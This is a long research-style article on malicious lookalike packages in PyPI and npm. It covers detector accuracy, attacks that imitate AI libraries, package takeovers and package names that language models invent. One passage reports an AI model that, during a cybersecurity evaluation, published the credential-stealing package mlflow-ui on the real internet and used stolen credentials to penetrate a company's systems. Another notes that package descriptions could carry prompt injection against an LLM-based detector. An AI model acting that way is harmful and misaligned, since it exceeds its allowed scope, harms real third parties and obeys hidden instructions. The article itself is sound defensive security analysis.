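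Many detectors have false-positive rates far above 0.1 percent. *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, puts the rates of existing PyPI tools at 15 to 30 percent. At 15 percent, fewer than one in a hundred alarms from the detector in the example would be correct.

### What spelling cannot show

A looser similarity threshold raises more false alarms and still misses many lookalikes. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, Neupane, Wyss and colleagues (2023) sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 mechanisms and found that many work through the meaning of a name. One attacker imitated the package bz2file with one called bzip. The names are four edits apart, but both suggest the same kind of file compression. Another attacker swapped the two halves of python-nmap, which moves every letter but keeps both words intact.

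Edit distance also misses lookalikes made by adding words. The domain example-login.com is six edits from example.com, and a threshold of six would match almost any short name to almost any other. A detector can look for the protected name inside longer ones, but it would also flag add-ons that honest developers have named after the package they extend.

Some attacks involve no misspelling. On Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, a model's full name includes its publisher's name. One lookalike that Jiang and colleagues describe kept the exact name of a Meta model but changed the publisher's name to one based on Facebook, Meta's former name. Attackers also register ordinary command words. A developer who wants npm's help page but leaves out the dashes may install a package called "help". In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's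 private one, and a public detector has no record of the private package.

Edit distance also works only when there is an original name to measure from. Of the 104 names in Churilov's list, 23 were more than two edits from every registered package, and a model may still recommend them. An AI agent can also pick a tool because of its description, so an attacker could copy that description and use it for a tool with an unrelated name, which a spelling comparison would not connect to the original.

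### Adding metadata

Detectors have therefore moved from checking the name to the package's metadata, such as its maintainer, age and description. ConfuGuard, which Jiang and colleagues developed with a security company, does this for six registries.

It starts with a list of trusted packages, which on npm and PyPI are those with at least 5,000 downloads a week. It compares other packages' names with those on the list using Levenshtein distance, with a limit of two, and embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to names so that names with similar meanings or parts get similar numbers. Jiang and colleagues adapted the model to software by training it on about 9.1 million package names. In a test on 1,239 known attacks, Levenshtein distance recognised 80 percent of the pairs and the adapted embeddings recognised 90 percent. The harmless pairs in this test were random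 unrelated names, so it is a weak measure of false alarms.

ConfuGuard passes the two closest matches to a filter that checks for signs that the similarity is harmless. A package counts as less suspicious if it has a different purpose from the trusted one, shares a maintainer with it or receives regular updates. A missing description makes it more suspicious. A language model assesses the criteria that require interpreting text, and the program adds up the results to produce a risk score for human analysts.

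*ConfuGuard* reports that its detector reduced false positives from 77 percent to 13 percent, but these figures measure different things. The 77 percent comes from a sample of packages that an earlier name-based search had flagged without finding malware. Of the 601 still available, the researchers judged 464 harmless and suspected that the other 137 were being held for future attacks. The 13 percent is 72 wrong flags divided by 543 packages, some of which were not harmless. The detector wrongly flagged 72 of the 463 harmless packages, or about 16 percent. A later version of the paper reports a smaller improvement, from 80 to 28 percent, and an average delay of 14 seconds per package for the metadata check.

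The filter also wrongly cleared 53 of 443 real attacks whose metadata was still available. In some cases, information was missing. In others, npm had removed the malware and taken over the name, and the filter treated npm as a trustworthy maintainer. This second error arises only after an attack is over, so the test somewhat understates how well the filter would do on new packages.

In daily use, human review became the bottleneck. Over about three months, the company's analysts worked through 1,561 flagged packages and classed 301 as threats, of which 63 contained malware and 230 looked like attacks that had not yet started. They labelled the other 1,260 as false positives, though Jiang and colleagues explain that many of these were possible slow attacks that nobody had reviewed. Another 37,266 flagged packages were still waiting and would take about six years to clear at the same pace.

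Ignoring lookalike packages that contain no malware would be risky, because attackers sometimes add it later. In 32 of the 240 confirmed npm attacks that Jiang and colleagues studied (13 percent), the attacker waited at least five days before adding the malware. During that time, a code scan would have found nothing, and the only warning signs were the name and metadata.

False alarms can also harm the owners of legitimate packages. ConfuGuard flagged a package that belonged to one of the company's customers because its name was very close to another's and it had no description. The customer felt this had damaged its reputation, and the company added a list of exempt customers.

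### When attackers forge the evidence

Metadata helps only while attackers don't fake it. Anyone can copy a description, link to a respectable code repository or fill in a licence. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such faking matters and added evidence that is harder to forge.

AgentGuard first compares names by meaning and spelling to find the package that a suspicious one may be imitating. It then calculates 18 features, including name similarity, metadata quality, the package's age and how closely its files, size, dependencies and code resemble those of the likely target. A statistical classifier turns these into a probability of attack.

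The researchers used two collections, one mainly of publicly documented attacks and the other an enlarged set of the cases that ConfuGuard's analysts had reviewed.

| Collection | Packages | Share that are attacks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented attacks | 1,841 | 75% | 98% | 92% |
| Cases reviewed by analysts | 2,337 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Precision fell partly because attacks make up a much smaller share of the second collection. But AgentGuard also wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless packages there, compared with 5 percent in the first, and missed more than a third of the attacks. The reviewed cases are harder and closer to what a defender sees in practice.

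Li and colleagues report that AgentGuard beat ConfuGuard on both collections. The size of its lead is uncertain because their figures for ConfuGuard are inconsistent. They report a precision of 55 percent for ConfuGuard on the reviewed cases, but the shares of attacks caught and harmless packages cleared in the same table imply about 29 percent. They also give no running time for AgentGuard.

Their most useful experiment removed groups of features. With name similarity alone, the classifier could barely tell attacks from harmless packages among the reviewed cases. Given a random pair of one attack and one harmless package, it would rank the attack as more suspicious 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With all the features, it would do so 83 percent of the time.

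Li and colleagues then simulated attackers who had forged the easily changed metadata. A version that relied on names and this metadata fell from catching 91 percent of the documented attacks to 11 percent, while the full AgentGuard fell only from 92 to 85 percent. The researchers conclude that comparing the code solves the problem of forged metadata, but on the reviewed cases the full version fell from 64 to 43 percent. A version that ignored only the forgeable metadata caught 61 percent of those cases with or without the forgery. It looks like the better choice for a defender who expects attackers to adapt, because it catches three percentage points less than the full version without forgery but 18 more with it.

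ConfuGuard has a related weakness because it uses a language model to read package descriptions. An attacker could use the description to instruct the model to treat the package as safe. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content as if they came from its user.

### Reading the code

Scanners that examine the whole package don't have to identify the name it imitates, if any. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of these tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The malicious set covers malware of every kind, including lookalikes.

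A build script and a password-stealing program may both run system commands and contact a server, and the tools differ mainly in how they deal with this ambiguity. Packj flags almost any use of such functions. GuardDog looks for signs of purpose, such as private data flowing to a network address. SAP compares statistical features of the files with those of past malware. SocketAI and IntelGuard both have a language model read the code, but IntelGuard first retrieves similar known attacks for comparison.

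About half of the test packages were malicious. The last column below shows precision recalculated from the same results as if one package in a thousand were malicious.

| Detector | Recall | Harmless packages flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (without running the code) | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98.2% | 6% |
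| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 4% |
| SAP (decision tree) | 65.6% | 0.07% | 99.9% | 49% |
| SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 6% |

IntelGuard had the best balance of precision and recall in the test, but about 94 percent of its alarms would be false at the lower base rate. SAP misses a third of the malware, but only about half of its alarms would be false. Both percentages are probably too high for a real registry, because Guo and colleagues chose heavily downloaded packages as their harmless examples, and such packages are larger and set off more false alarms than average. SAP's figure is based on only about five false alarms, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

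SAP's worse problem is that its recall drops on newer malware, from 87 percent for 2021 samples to 39 percent for 2023 samples. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had switched to shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages, rather than becoming more sophisticated. Eighty percent of the malware in the collection used no disguise. In 21 percent of cases, some of them also in that group, the attack consisted entirely of an installation command in the package's settings file, which a tool that reads only program code would miss.

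Detection tools differ in speed as much as in accuracy. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and caught twice as many attacks as SocketAI, which took 146 seconds. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same underlying language model, so IntelGuard's much higher recall came from the examples it retrieved and the way it presented the code.

Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, report what may be the best combination of high recall and few false alarms. Their system uses several language-model agents to decode hidden code and investigate suspicious web addresses. It caught 98.4 percent of 500 malicious PyPI packages and wrongly flagged 0.08 percent of 2,500 harmless ones. If one package in a thousand were malicious, 55 percent of its alarms would be right. But the 0.08 percent comes from only two wrongly flagged packages. The true rate could easily be three times as high, and then about 29 percent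 of alarms would be right.

CHASE is also slow, taking a median of 4.5 minutes per package. To check about 2,500 packages a day, the volume in the PyPI trial, a registry would need roughly eight servers like the researchers' running around the clock. PyPI may be able to afford that, but waiting for the result before publishing would delay each new package by several minutes.

Guo and colleagues recommend running a lightweight scanner on every package and a language model only on those it flags. GuardDog could screen 2,500 packages in under two hours on one machine. When both GuardDog and IntelGuard had to agree, they wrongly flagged about 0.4 percent of the harmless packages. At the lower base rate, that would bring precision to about 18 percent, three times IntelGuard's figure alone. However, recall falls to 86 percent because a malicious package gets through if either tool misses it.

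## How do malicious packages imitate AI libraries?

Attackers imitate AI libraries by publishing packages whose names contain a well-known product's name, usually with a letter or a word added. A developer who installs one by mistake can lose passwords and access keys within seconds. PyPI blocked the best-documented lookalikes of 2025 and 2026 within half an hour, and few machines installed them. Attackers have also taken over packages that AI developers already use.

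### When the code runs

A package's code runs with the same rights as the person or program that installed it, so it can read any file they can. Code on a web page normally can't read the visitor's files, because the browser confines it.

That code can start during installation. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, explains that pip, the standard installer for Python, runs a setup.py file written by the package's creator. The installers for JavaScript and Ruby give attackers similar opportunities. Pip skips this step when a package arrives ready-built, but the code can still run when a program imports the package (loads it for use) or when the developer types a command that the package added. Toda and Mori cite an earlier study in which 87.6 percent of malicious PyPI packages ran their harmful code at installation or import.

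A package can also install a file that runs every time Python starts. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes malware that used such a file and kept running after the developer uninstalled the package.

Developers' machines hold a lot that is worth stealing. Many programs read their passwords from environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program it starts. These variables often include database passwords and API keys, the strings that identify a customer to an online service, and malicious code can copy them all in one step. An AI developer is likely to have keys for a model provider, which charges by use, and for a cloud company that rents out expensive processors.

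### Why a few installations are enough

The formula for a squatter's profit, N × p × q × v − c, shows how much this changes the business. In the earlier example, a visit to a parked domain earned five cents on average, so a $10 name needed 200 visits to cover its cost.

Suppose instead that one installation in 20 exposes a key the attacker can use, and that such a key is worth $500. Each installation is then worth $25 on average, 500 times as much as the visit. PyPI charges nothing for a name, so the main cost is the attacker's work. If that work costs $100, four installations cover it. These figures are invented, like those for the domain, but the attacker would still profit if keys were worth far less.

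An attacker needs so few installations that even very rare mistakes can make a lookalike profitable. If a real package has 800,000 installations a day and one in 100,000 goes to the lookalike, the lookalike gets eight installations a day and breaks even in half a day.

A domain squatter can usually keep a name for a year, but a registry may remove a malicious package in minutes. If PyPI blocks this lookalike after 18 minutes, developers will have tried to install the real package about 10,000 times. The attacker can expect a tenth of an installation of the lookalike, worth $2.50, and loses money. An attacker who publishes the same code under 100 names, each imitating an equally popular package, can expect $250 and makes a profit again. Fast removal therefore favours attackers who publish in bulk, unless the registry recognises the shared code and blocks all the packages at once.

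### An experiment with 200 wrong names

Nikolai Tschacher measured how often people install the wrong package. Edge reports that, for a thesis he described publicly in 2016, Tschacher uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, npm and Ruby's registry, RubyGems, under names that users might type by mistake. Each contained a harmless program that notified his server and warned the user about the mistake.

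Over about two months, reports came from more than 17,000 internet addresses, or roughly 87 per package. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of them, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. In 43 percent of cases, the installation ran with administrator rights, which would have given an attacker control of the whole machine. A few reports came from US government and military networks.

Tschacher's numbers are better evidence than download counts because he received a report only if his code had run. They still include automated systems, since about 10 percent of the addresses he could trace to a named host belonged to Amazon's cloud service. His packages also stayed online for weeks with the knowledge of PyPI's operators, so his results show how many machines a lookalike can reach when nobody removes it.

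The same experiment also revealed mistakes that weren't typos. For part of it, Tschacher's program searched each machine's command history for other package names that had failed to install. People had tried the names of features already built into Python, names of well-known tools that weren't Python packages, and shortened forms of real names. He registered some of these for the second phase, with good success. PyPI's operators asked him to stop reading command histories.

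### Thirteen ways to choose a confusing name

*Beyond Typosquatting* includes such mistakes among its 13 mechanisms. The researchers derived the mechanisms from 1,232 attacks that security companies, registries and others had publicly described as relying on a confusing name. Five researchers sorted samples independently and revised the categories until they almost always agreed.

| How the attacker forms the name | Documented example |
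|---|---|
| Adds a word at the start or end | dateutil → python3-dateutil |
| Reorders the parts | libhtml5 → html5lib |
| Changes hyphens, dots or underscores | active-support → activesupport |
| Changes the grammatical form | serialize → serializes |
| Drops the marks that set off the publisher's name | @cicada/render → cicada-render |
| Substitutes a word with a similar meaning | electron-native-notify → electron-native-notification |
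| Substitutes a familiar word with another meaning | discord.js → discord.app |
| Uses a similar sound | uglify-js → uglyfi.js |
| Removes a part | pwdhash → pwd |
| Uses another regional spelling | colorama → colourama |
| Uses a similar-looking letter | django → diango |
| Makes any other one-character change | crypto → crypt |
| Uses a familiar term without imitating a particular package | applogger-ruby |

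The researchers conclude that typing errors explain only a minority of attacks, because 82 percent fall into the first eleven categories. That share depends heavily on two campaigns. One produced 722 names by changing the punctuation in Ruby package names, and the other produced about 200 npm names by leaving out the publisher. The paper's counts imply that at most a third of the remaining 300 or so attacks fall into those eleven categories. Most of the rest were one-character changes. IQT's *bewear python typosquatting is about more than typos*, which examined attacks on PyPI from 2017 to 2020, likewise found that attackers exploited both misspelling and confusion about the right name.

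The last category in the table is well suited to AI because when a model suddenly becomes famous, many developers want a package for it before they know what the package is called or whether one exists. An attacker can register an official-sounding name without having to imitate an existing package.

### Imitations of AI products

Four packages from 2025 and 2026 show how much, and how little, investigators can usually find out.

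| Package | What it imitated | Date | Time until PyPI blocked it | Recorded downloads | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseeek | The AI company DeepSeek | 29 January 2025 | 29 minutes | 222, including deepseekai | Stole environment variables when the user typed the package's command |
| deepseekai | The AI company DeepSeek | 29 January 2025 | 8 minutes | Included above | The same |
| mlflow-ui | MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments | 18 July 2026 | 18 minutes | 19 with pip | Stole credentials |
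| nebulallm | Unknown | 25 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Fetched Windows malware during installation |

Positive Technologies, the security company that found the two DeepSeek packages, gives a minute-by-minute account in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*. Its scanner monitors new PyPI uploads, and PyPI blocked both packages after the company reported them. The code sent stolen data to an ordinary online service for connecting applications, and its comments suggested that an AI assistant had helped write it.

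SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* reports over 200 downloads, but Positive Technologies' figures by download method suggest far fewer victims. Only 18 of the 222 downloads used pip. Another 18 came from bandersnatch, a program that copies PyPI's contents to other servers, and the rest came from browsers, scripts and unidentified tools. Some of the 18 pip downloads were probably deliberate, since security researchers also use pip to fetch packages for testing. Even a developer who installed one of the packages by mistake lost nothing until they typed its command. The number of people robbed could be anywhere from zero to about 18.

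An AI model published the package mlflow-ui during a security test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed the case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*, names the model as Claude Mythos 5. The case doesn't show which products criminals prefer to imitate, but it is unusually well measured.

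Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of a newsletter on investigative methods, looked up the package in public download records. On the day it appeared, mlflow-ui had 19 pip downloads and the real MLflow had about 778,000. Hakan suggests that if 1 percent of those had gone to the lookalike, it would have stolen some 7,800 sets of credentials on its first day. The same records make that share look much too high. At its average rate, the real package would have had about 9,700 downloads in the 18 minutes before PyPI blocked the lookalike. Even if all 19 downloads of the lookalike were mistakes, they would be only 0.2 percent of that number. The true share must be lower still, since scanners fetch new packages as soon as they appear.

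Scanners usually add only harmless noise to these counts, but here one of them was a victim. According to the security company StepSecurity, the package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The hidden code stole that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. In the formula, q is normally zero for a scanner, but not if the scanner runs suspicious code on a machine that holds working passwords.

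OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) labels nebulallm typosquatting but doesn't identify the package it imitated. The name may just combine a pleasant word with "LLM" (large language model), in which case it uses a familiar term without imitating a particular package. Its code ran during installation and downloaded a script, which downloaded a Windows program library containing malware. A developer who installed the package on Windows would therefore have had no chance to inspect the code before it ran.

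The short lifetimes in the table come from packages that somebody noticed. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers found it in November 2024. By then it had 37,100 downloads, an average of fewer than 30 a day. A lookalike that goes unnoticed for years can therefore collect far more downloads than one that imitates a famous product and is noticed immediately.

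### Do attackers follow the news?

Squatters registered more misspellings of popular websites than of obscure ones. The pattern should be even stronger for packages because downloads are so uneven. *Beyond Typosquatting* cites an estimate that the most popular 1 percent of packages receive more than 99 percent of downloads. Package names are free to register, so attackers can also target obscure packages, but most of these get too few installations to produce any mistakes.

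The DeepSeek packages fit the prediction well. They appeared nine days after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, and came from an account created in June 2023 that had no other activity. Positive Technologies attributes the timing to the publicity, which seems the best explanation.

One clear case doesn't establish a pattern, though, and the published cases are a biased sample. Security companies look for imitations of products in the news because their customers worry about them, and journalists prefer to write about those too. An imitation of an obscure library may get only a line in a database. To test the prediction properly, somebody would have to count the lookalikes of every AI library and compare the totals with the libraries' popularity, as Moore and Edelman did for websites.

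Some attackers avoid famous names. The Hacker News describes eight PyPI packages that the security company Island linked to a single campaign, which began in September 2026 and was still active in December. All posed as small, general-purpose tools, such as a mail reader, and none imitated another package. The mail reader worked as advertised, but its harmful code stayed encrypted until it ran alongside requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. A developer's project would often have loaded requests, while a scanner usually wouldn't. The attacker also split the code between two packages from different accounts, so neither looked malicious when scanned alone.

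Such an attacker gives up the installations that a lookalike would get by mistake and has to persuade developers to choose the package for its own sake, but detectors have no suspicious resemblance to find. If detectors get better at spotting lookalikes of well-known AI libraries, more attackers may use this approach, so a fall in the number of lookalikes would not prove that developers were safer.

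### Are a few operators responsible?

For packages in general, documented attacks were even more concentrated than typo domains. In *Beyond Typosquatting*, seven campaigns account for 1,077 of the 1,232 attacks, or 87 percent, and the largest alone accounts for 59 percent. A campaign here means at least ten packages that the same person or group uploaded in a coordinated way.

The proposed explanation for domain squatting was that squatters spread one-time costs over many names. The package data support this. In five of the seven campaigns, most names came from a single category, as one would expect if an attacker wrote a program to generate one kind of variation and ran it on a long list of popular packages. Attackers have kept publishing in bulk since then. In March 2024, according to Toda and Mori, a mass upload of lookalikes forced PyPI to suspend new packages temporarily.

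The 87 percent figure probably overstates how concentrated the attacks were. Hundreds of packages with the same code are easy to link and appealing for security companies to write about, while a single package from a careful attacker may never be found. A security company's report on one big campaign also adds hundreds of entries at once, and two such reports supplied three quarters of the data.

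There are too few cases to measure whether a few attackers publish most of the packages that imitate AI libraries. One account published both DeepSeek packages. The campaign that Island found apparently had one attacker but used several accounts to publish eight packages, so counting accounts would have overstated the number of attackers. However, the DeepSeek code shows signs of AI assistance, which reduces the up-front work of an attack and so gives less reason to expect a few attackers to dominate.

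### Taking over the genuine package

An attacker who can publish a new version of a real package doesn't need anyone to make a mistake. Developers get the malicious version when they type the correct name or their software updates itself. Toda and Mori recount that in December 2024 an attacker exploited the automated publishing process of ultralytics, the official package for a popular image-recognition model, and added code that used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

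Three further cases followed within two months in late 2026. In September, an attacker compromised packages from MemTensor, which makes long-term memory software for language models and agents. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the genuine packages on both npm and PyPI installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

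In October, another attack compromised LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many providers. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers used stolen access tokens for GitHub, the site where developers store and review code, both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second person to approve each release offers little protection if the attacker can also act as that person.

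LiteLLM was an especially valuable target because companies store their keys for several model providers in it. According to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*, the malicious version stole those keys and cloud credentials, and its code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The malicious version could also load more code from a remote server, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026).

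Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that in November attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes code that, like LiteLLM's, ran every time Python started and looked for credentials to Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's automated build system.

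A takeover appeals to attackers because it can make p in the formula thousands of times larger. For a lookalike, p is the tiny share of developers who get the name wrong, whereas for a takeover it is the share who fetch the newest version while the malicious one is available. If an attacker controlled a package as popular as MLflow for half an hour, people and machines would download it about 16,000 times. Many of those downloads would come from mirrors or from projects that keep to an older version, but if one in ten installed the new version, the attacker would reach about 1,600 machines, compared with the 15 that ran the lookalike mlflow-ui.

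Takeovers are harder than lookalikes because the attacker first has to steal someone's right to publish. That may take skill and patience, but some attackers have plenty of both. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on trusted open-source packages. A lookalike can also help an attacker carry out a takeover. If the developer who installs it maintains a popular package, the stolen credentials may be what the attacker needs to take that package over.

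Lookalikes and other purpose-built malicious packages almost certainly far outnumber genuine packages that attackers have taken over. ReversingLabs' *Malicious npm campaign targets developers integrating Twilio* estimates that attackers now compromise well-known packages almost every month. A public database of malicious packages lists nebulallm as entry 18,297 for 2026, so if it numbers its entries in order, it had recorded more than 18,000 cases that year by late October. That total includes genuine packages that were taken over, so it can't give an exact ratio.

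Package counts don't measure damage, however. A fair comparison would require knowing how many credentials thieves stole by each route and what they did with them, but victims rarely publish this information. The differences in reach still suggest that one takeover of a popular AI package does more harm than hundreds of lookalikes that PyPI blocks within minutes. Defenders who check only for suspicious names would have missed all three takeovers in late 2026, because those packages had the right names.

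## What happens when the model invents the name?

When a developer asks a language model for code, the answer often includes packages to install, and some of those packages don't exist. Usually the installer reports an error and nothing else happens. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, collect the names it invents and register them with malware inside. Registration is free and many of the invented names recur, so the domain record predicts that attackers will rush to register them, but there was very little sign of this by November 2026.

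### Where invented names come from

A language model writes a package name like any other text, piece by piece, favouring pieces likely to follow the text so far. This process doesn't check whether the package exists unless the surrounding software looks the name up. A made-up name that follows the usual patterns can therefore come out as easily as a real one.

Some invented names blend two real ones. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas reports that models have combined the names of two JavaScript tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift. Durnas also reports that 8.7 percent of the Python package names that models invented in one large test were the names of real JavaScript packages.

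Other errors arise because a Python package's import name can differ from its package name. A developer installs Pillow but writes `import PIL`, and installs opencv-python but writes `import cv2`. Tutorials often refer to a package by its import name or some other informal name. Churilov suggests that models trained on the same tutorials learn the same wrong name.

Models also overapply naming conventions. On npm, an organisation can publish packages under its own prefix, called a scope, such as @ember. Programs built with the Ember framework use a module called @ember/service. Its name follows the npm convention, but there is no package of that name to install because Ember ships the module only as part of its main package.

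A model is more likely to invent a package name when it has seen little about the subject. Durnas recounts how a colleague, Mackenzie Jackson, asked a model to connect a JavaScript program to OrientDB, a database that few people use with JavaScript. No package obviously did the job, and the model made up names for packages that would.

### Why the same names come back

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!*, the baseline for research on these errors. Half of their prompts were popular questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and the researchers compared the package names in them with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

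Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were on neither list. The three commercial models, all versions of OpenAI's GPT, averaged 5.2 percent and the open models 21.7 percent. These rates depend heavily on the method. For GPT-4, Spracklen and colleagues measured 4.05 percent, while an earlier, smaller test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found 22.2 percent.

To find out whether the errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never came back. They also restricted the models to more probable words, which should remove errors caused by an unlucky draw. The rate of invented names rose slightly, so in many cases the invented name is the model's most probable output.

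That helps an attacker, but the experiment repeated each prompt word for word, and real users phrase their requests differently. The names also varied a lot between models, and 81 percent of them were never produced by more than one model. The 440,445 errors were spread over 205,474 different names, or about two errors per name.

### Five models in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In April 2026 he collected one response per model for each prompt, 199,840 in total after excluding five missing responses. In version 4 of his paper, from November 2026, he checked the names against the live registries.

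| Model | Invented names as a share of package mentions | Responses with at least one invented name | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in another because it often gave no usable code, and a response without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it on its lowest reasoning setting to save money.

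The best of these models did no better than the best one in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 3.59 percent. The main change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now performs like the commercial ones. The comparison between the two years is only approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took his from installation commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

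Smaller models still invent many more names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7 percent of the package names they wrote for Python. One of these, Qwen-1.5b, invented 48,330 of its 100,896 names. Mistakenly counting modules that come with Python as missing packages would have raised the average to 32.3 percent.

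The overlap between models is more useful than an overall rate to an attacker deciding which names to register. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five models produced 104 of them. These shared names make up less than 5 percent of the list but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42 percent. An attacker who registered just one of them could reach users of all five models. As the comparison with edit distance showed, 54 of the 104 are one edit away from a real package, and those 54 account for more than half of the shared names' mentions.

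Even so, a shared name appeared only about 26 times on average, or once in 7,700 responses. The other 2,178 names averaged fewer than two appearances each, or roughly once in 119,000 responses. Churilov's prompts deliberately cover a wide range of subjects, so a name tied to a popular subject could appear much more often in practice.

### Why 127 became 104

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, a figure that spread widely. When he rechecked his stored data, he found that the list had contained 139 names, and he removed 35 of them.

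Twenty-six of the names came only from correct import statements. The models had written statements like `import PIL`, and the earlier method had looked for a package called PIL. Five names belonged to packages that already existed, which he had missed because his package lists were older than the responses. One was an error in extracting the name, and he could not determine the status of the last three.

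The new check is much stricter. Churilov queried each registry in two independent ways, repeated the queries at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only if all the answers agreed. For names that existed, he compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's response. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Some rarer import names probably remain in the totals, because his list of known mismatches has only about 1,157 entries.

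### An accidental experiment

In April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day he uploaded it to a public website by mistake. The list stayed public until November, so he could test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. He committed to a method in writing before checking any registrations.

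For the main test, he compared the published names with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and frequency. None of the 87 published names in this comparison had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. Across all 2,282 names, the registration rates for the two groups were almost identical.

| | Names | Registered within about six months |
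|---|---|---|
| Published | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Never published | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |

The study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. With these group sizes, Churilov would have had a good chance of detecting an increase only if publication had raised the rate from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent or more. The 95 percent confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but an increase of that size would more than triple the 1 percent rate.

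The list also got little exposure. People downloaded one archived copy 20 times and publicly copied the other once, so perhaps no attacker ever saw it. An attacker didn't need the list anyway, because the prompts are public and Churilov's own run cost about $1,160 in model providers' fees, or roughly 50 cents per name found. His result is better evidence of how many invented names people register than of the effect of publishing them.

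At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a reservation, and the single published name also led to an empty package. Churilov did not look inside the remaining 22. Some may be attacks, but some are probably coincidences, because developers register new packages every day and models tend to invent names that a developer might also choose. The study had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had produced, so it could not measure how often such coincidences happen.

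Coincidence may explain much of the 1 percent. Domain squatters favoured names with more traffic, so if slopsquatters were behind most of these registrations, they should have favoured the 104 names that all five models produce. But those names were registered no more often than the rest.

The registries' rules may have contributed to this pattern. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the PyPI names on his earlier list open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. In total, 53 of the 139 names were available. If the same share of all 2,282 invented names was available, people registered about 3 percent of the available names in six months.

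### Names that already exist

Churilov counted a name as invented only if it had no package in April 2026, so his 1 percent leaves out any name that somebody, including an attacker, had already registered. He did find at least 23 names that models suggested and that had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, where the registry had replaced the malware with a placeholder, and the other ten were PyPI packages that no longer exist. This doesn't show that the attackers chose those names by studying models, since a good misspelling might work on both people and models.

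Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is the right one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested this with two of Meta's Llama models, which developers can run on their own machines. They wrote 300 requests for Python code, 105 of them designed to provoke errors. Their detector looked up each package name on PyPI and, if the package existed, used a classifier to judge whether its name and metadata looked suspicious.

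The detector flagged 179 of the 823 names it examined. Of those, 89 had no package on PyPI. The other 90 were already there, so a simple existence check would have let them all through. Raj and Sahu describe these 90 as squats and low-quality lookalikes.

Their evidence doesn't fully support that description. They didn't inspect the packages' code, and about 82 percent of the classifier's signal came from two facts, the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub. One flagged name, haystack, had belonged to a well-known project that now uses another name.

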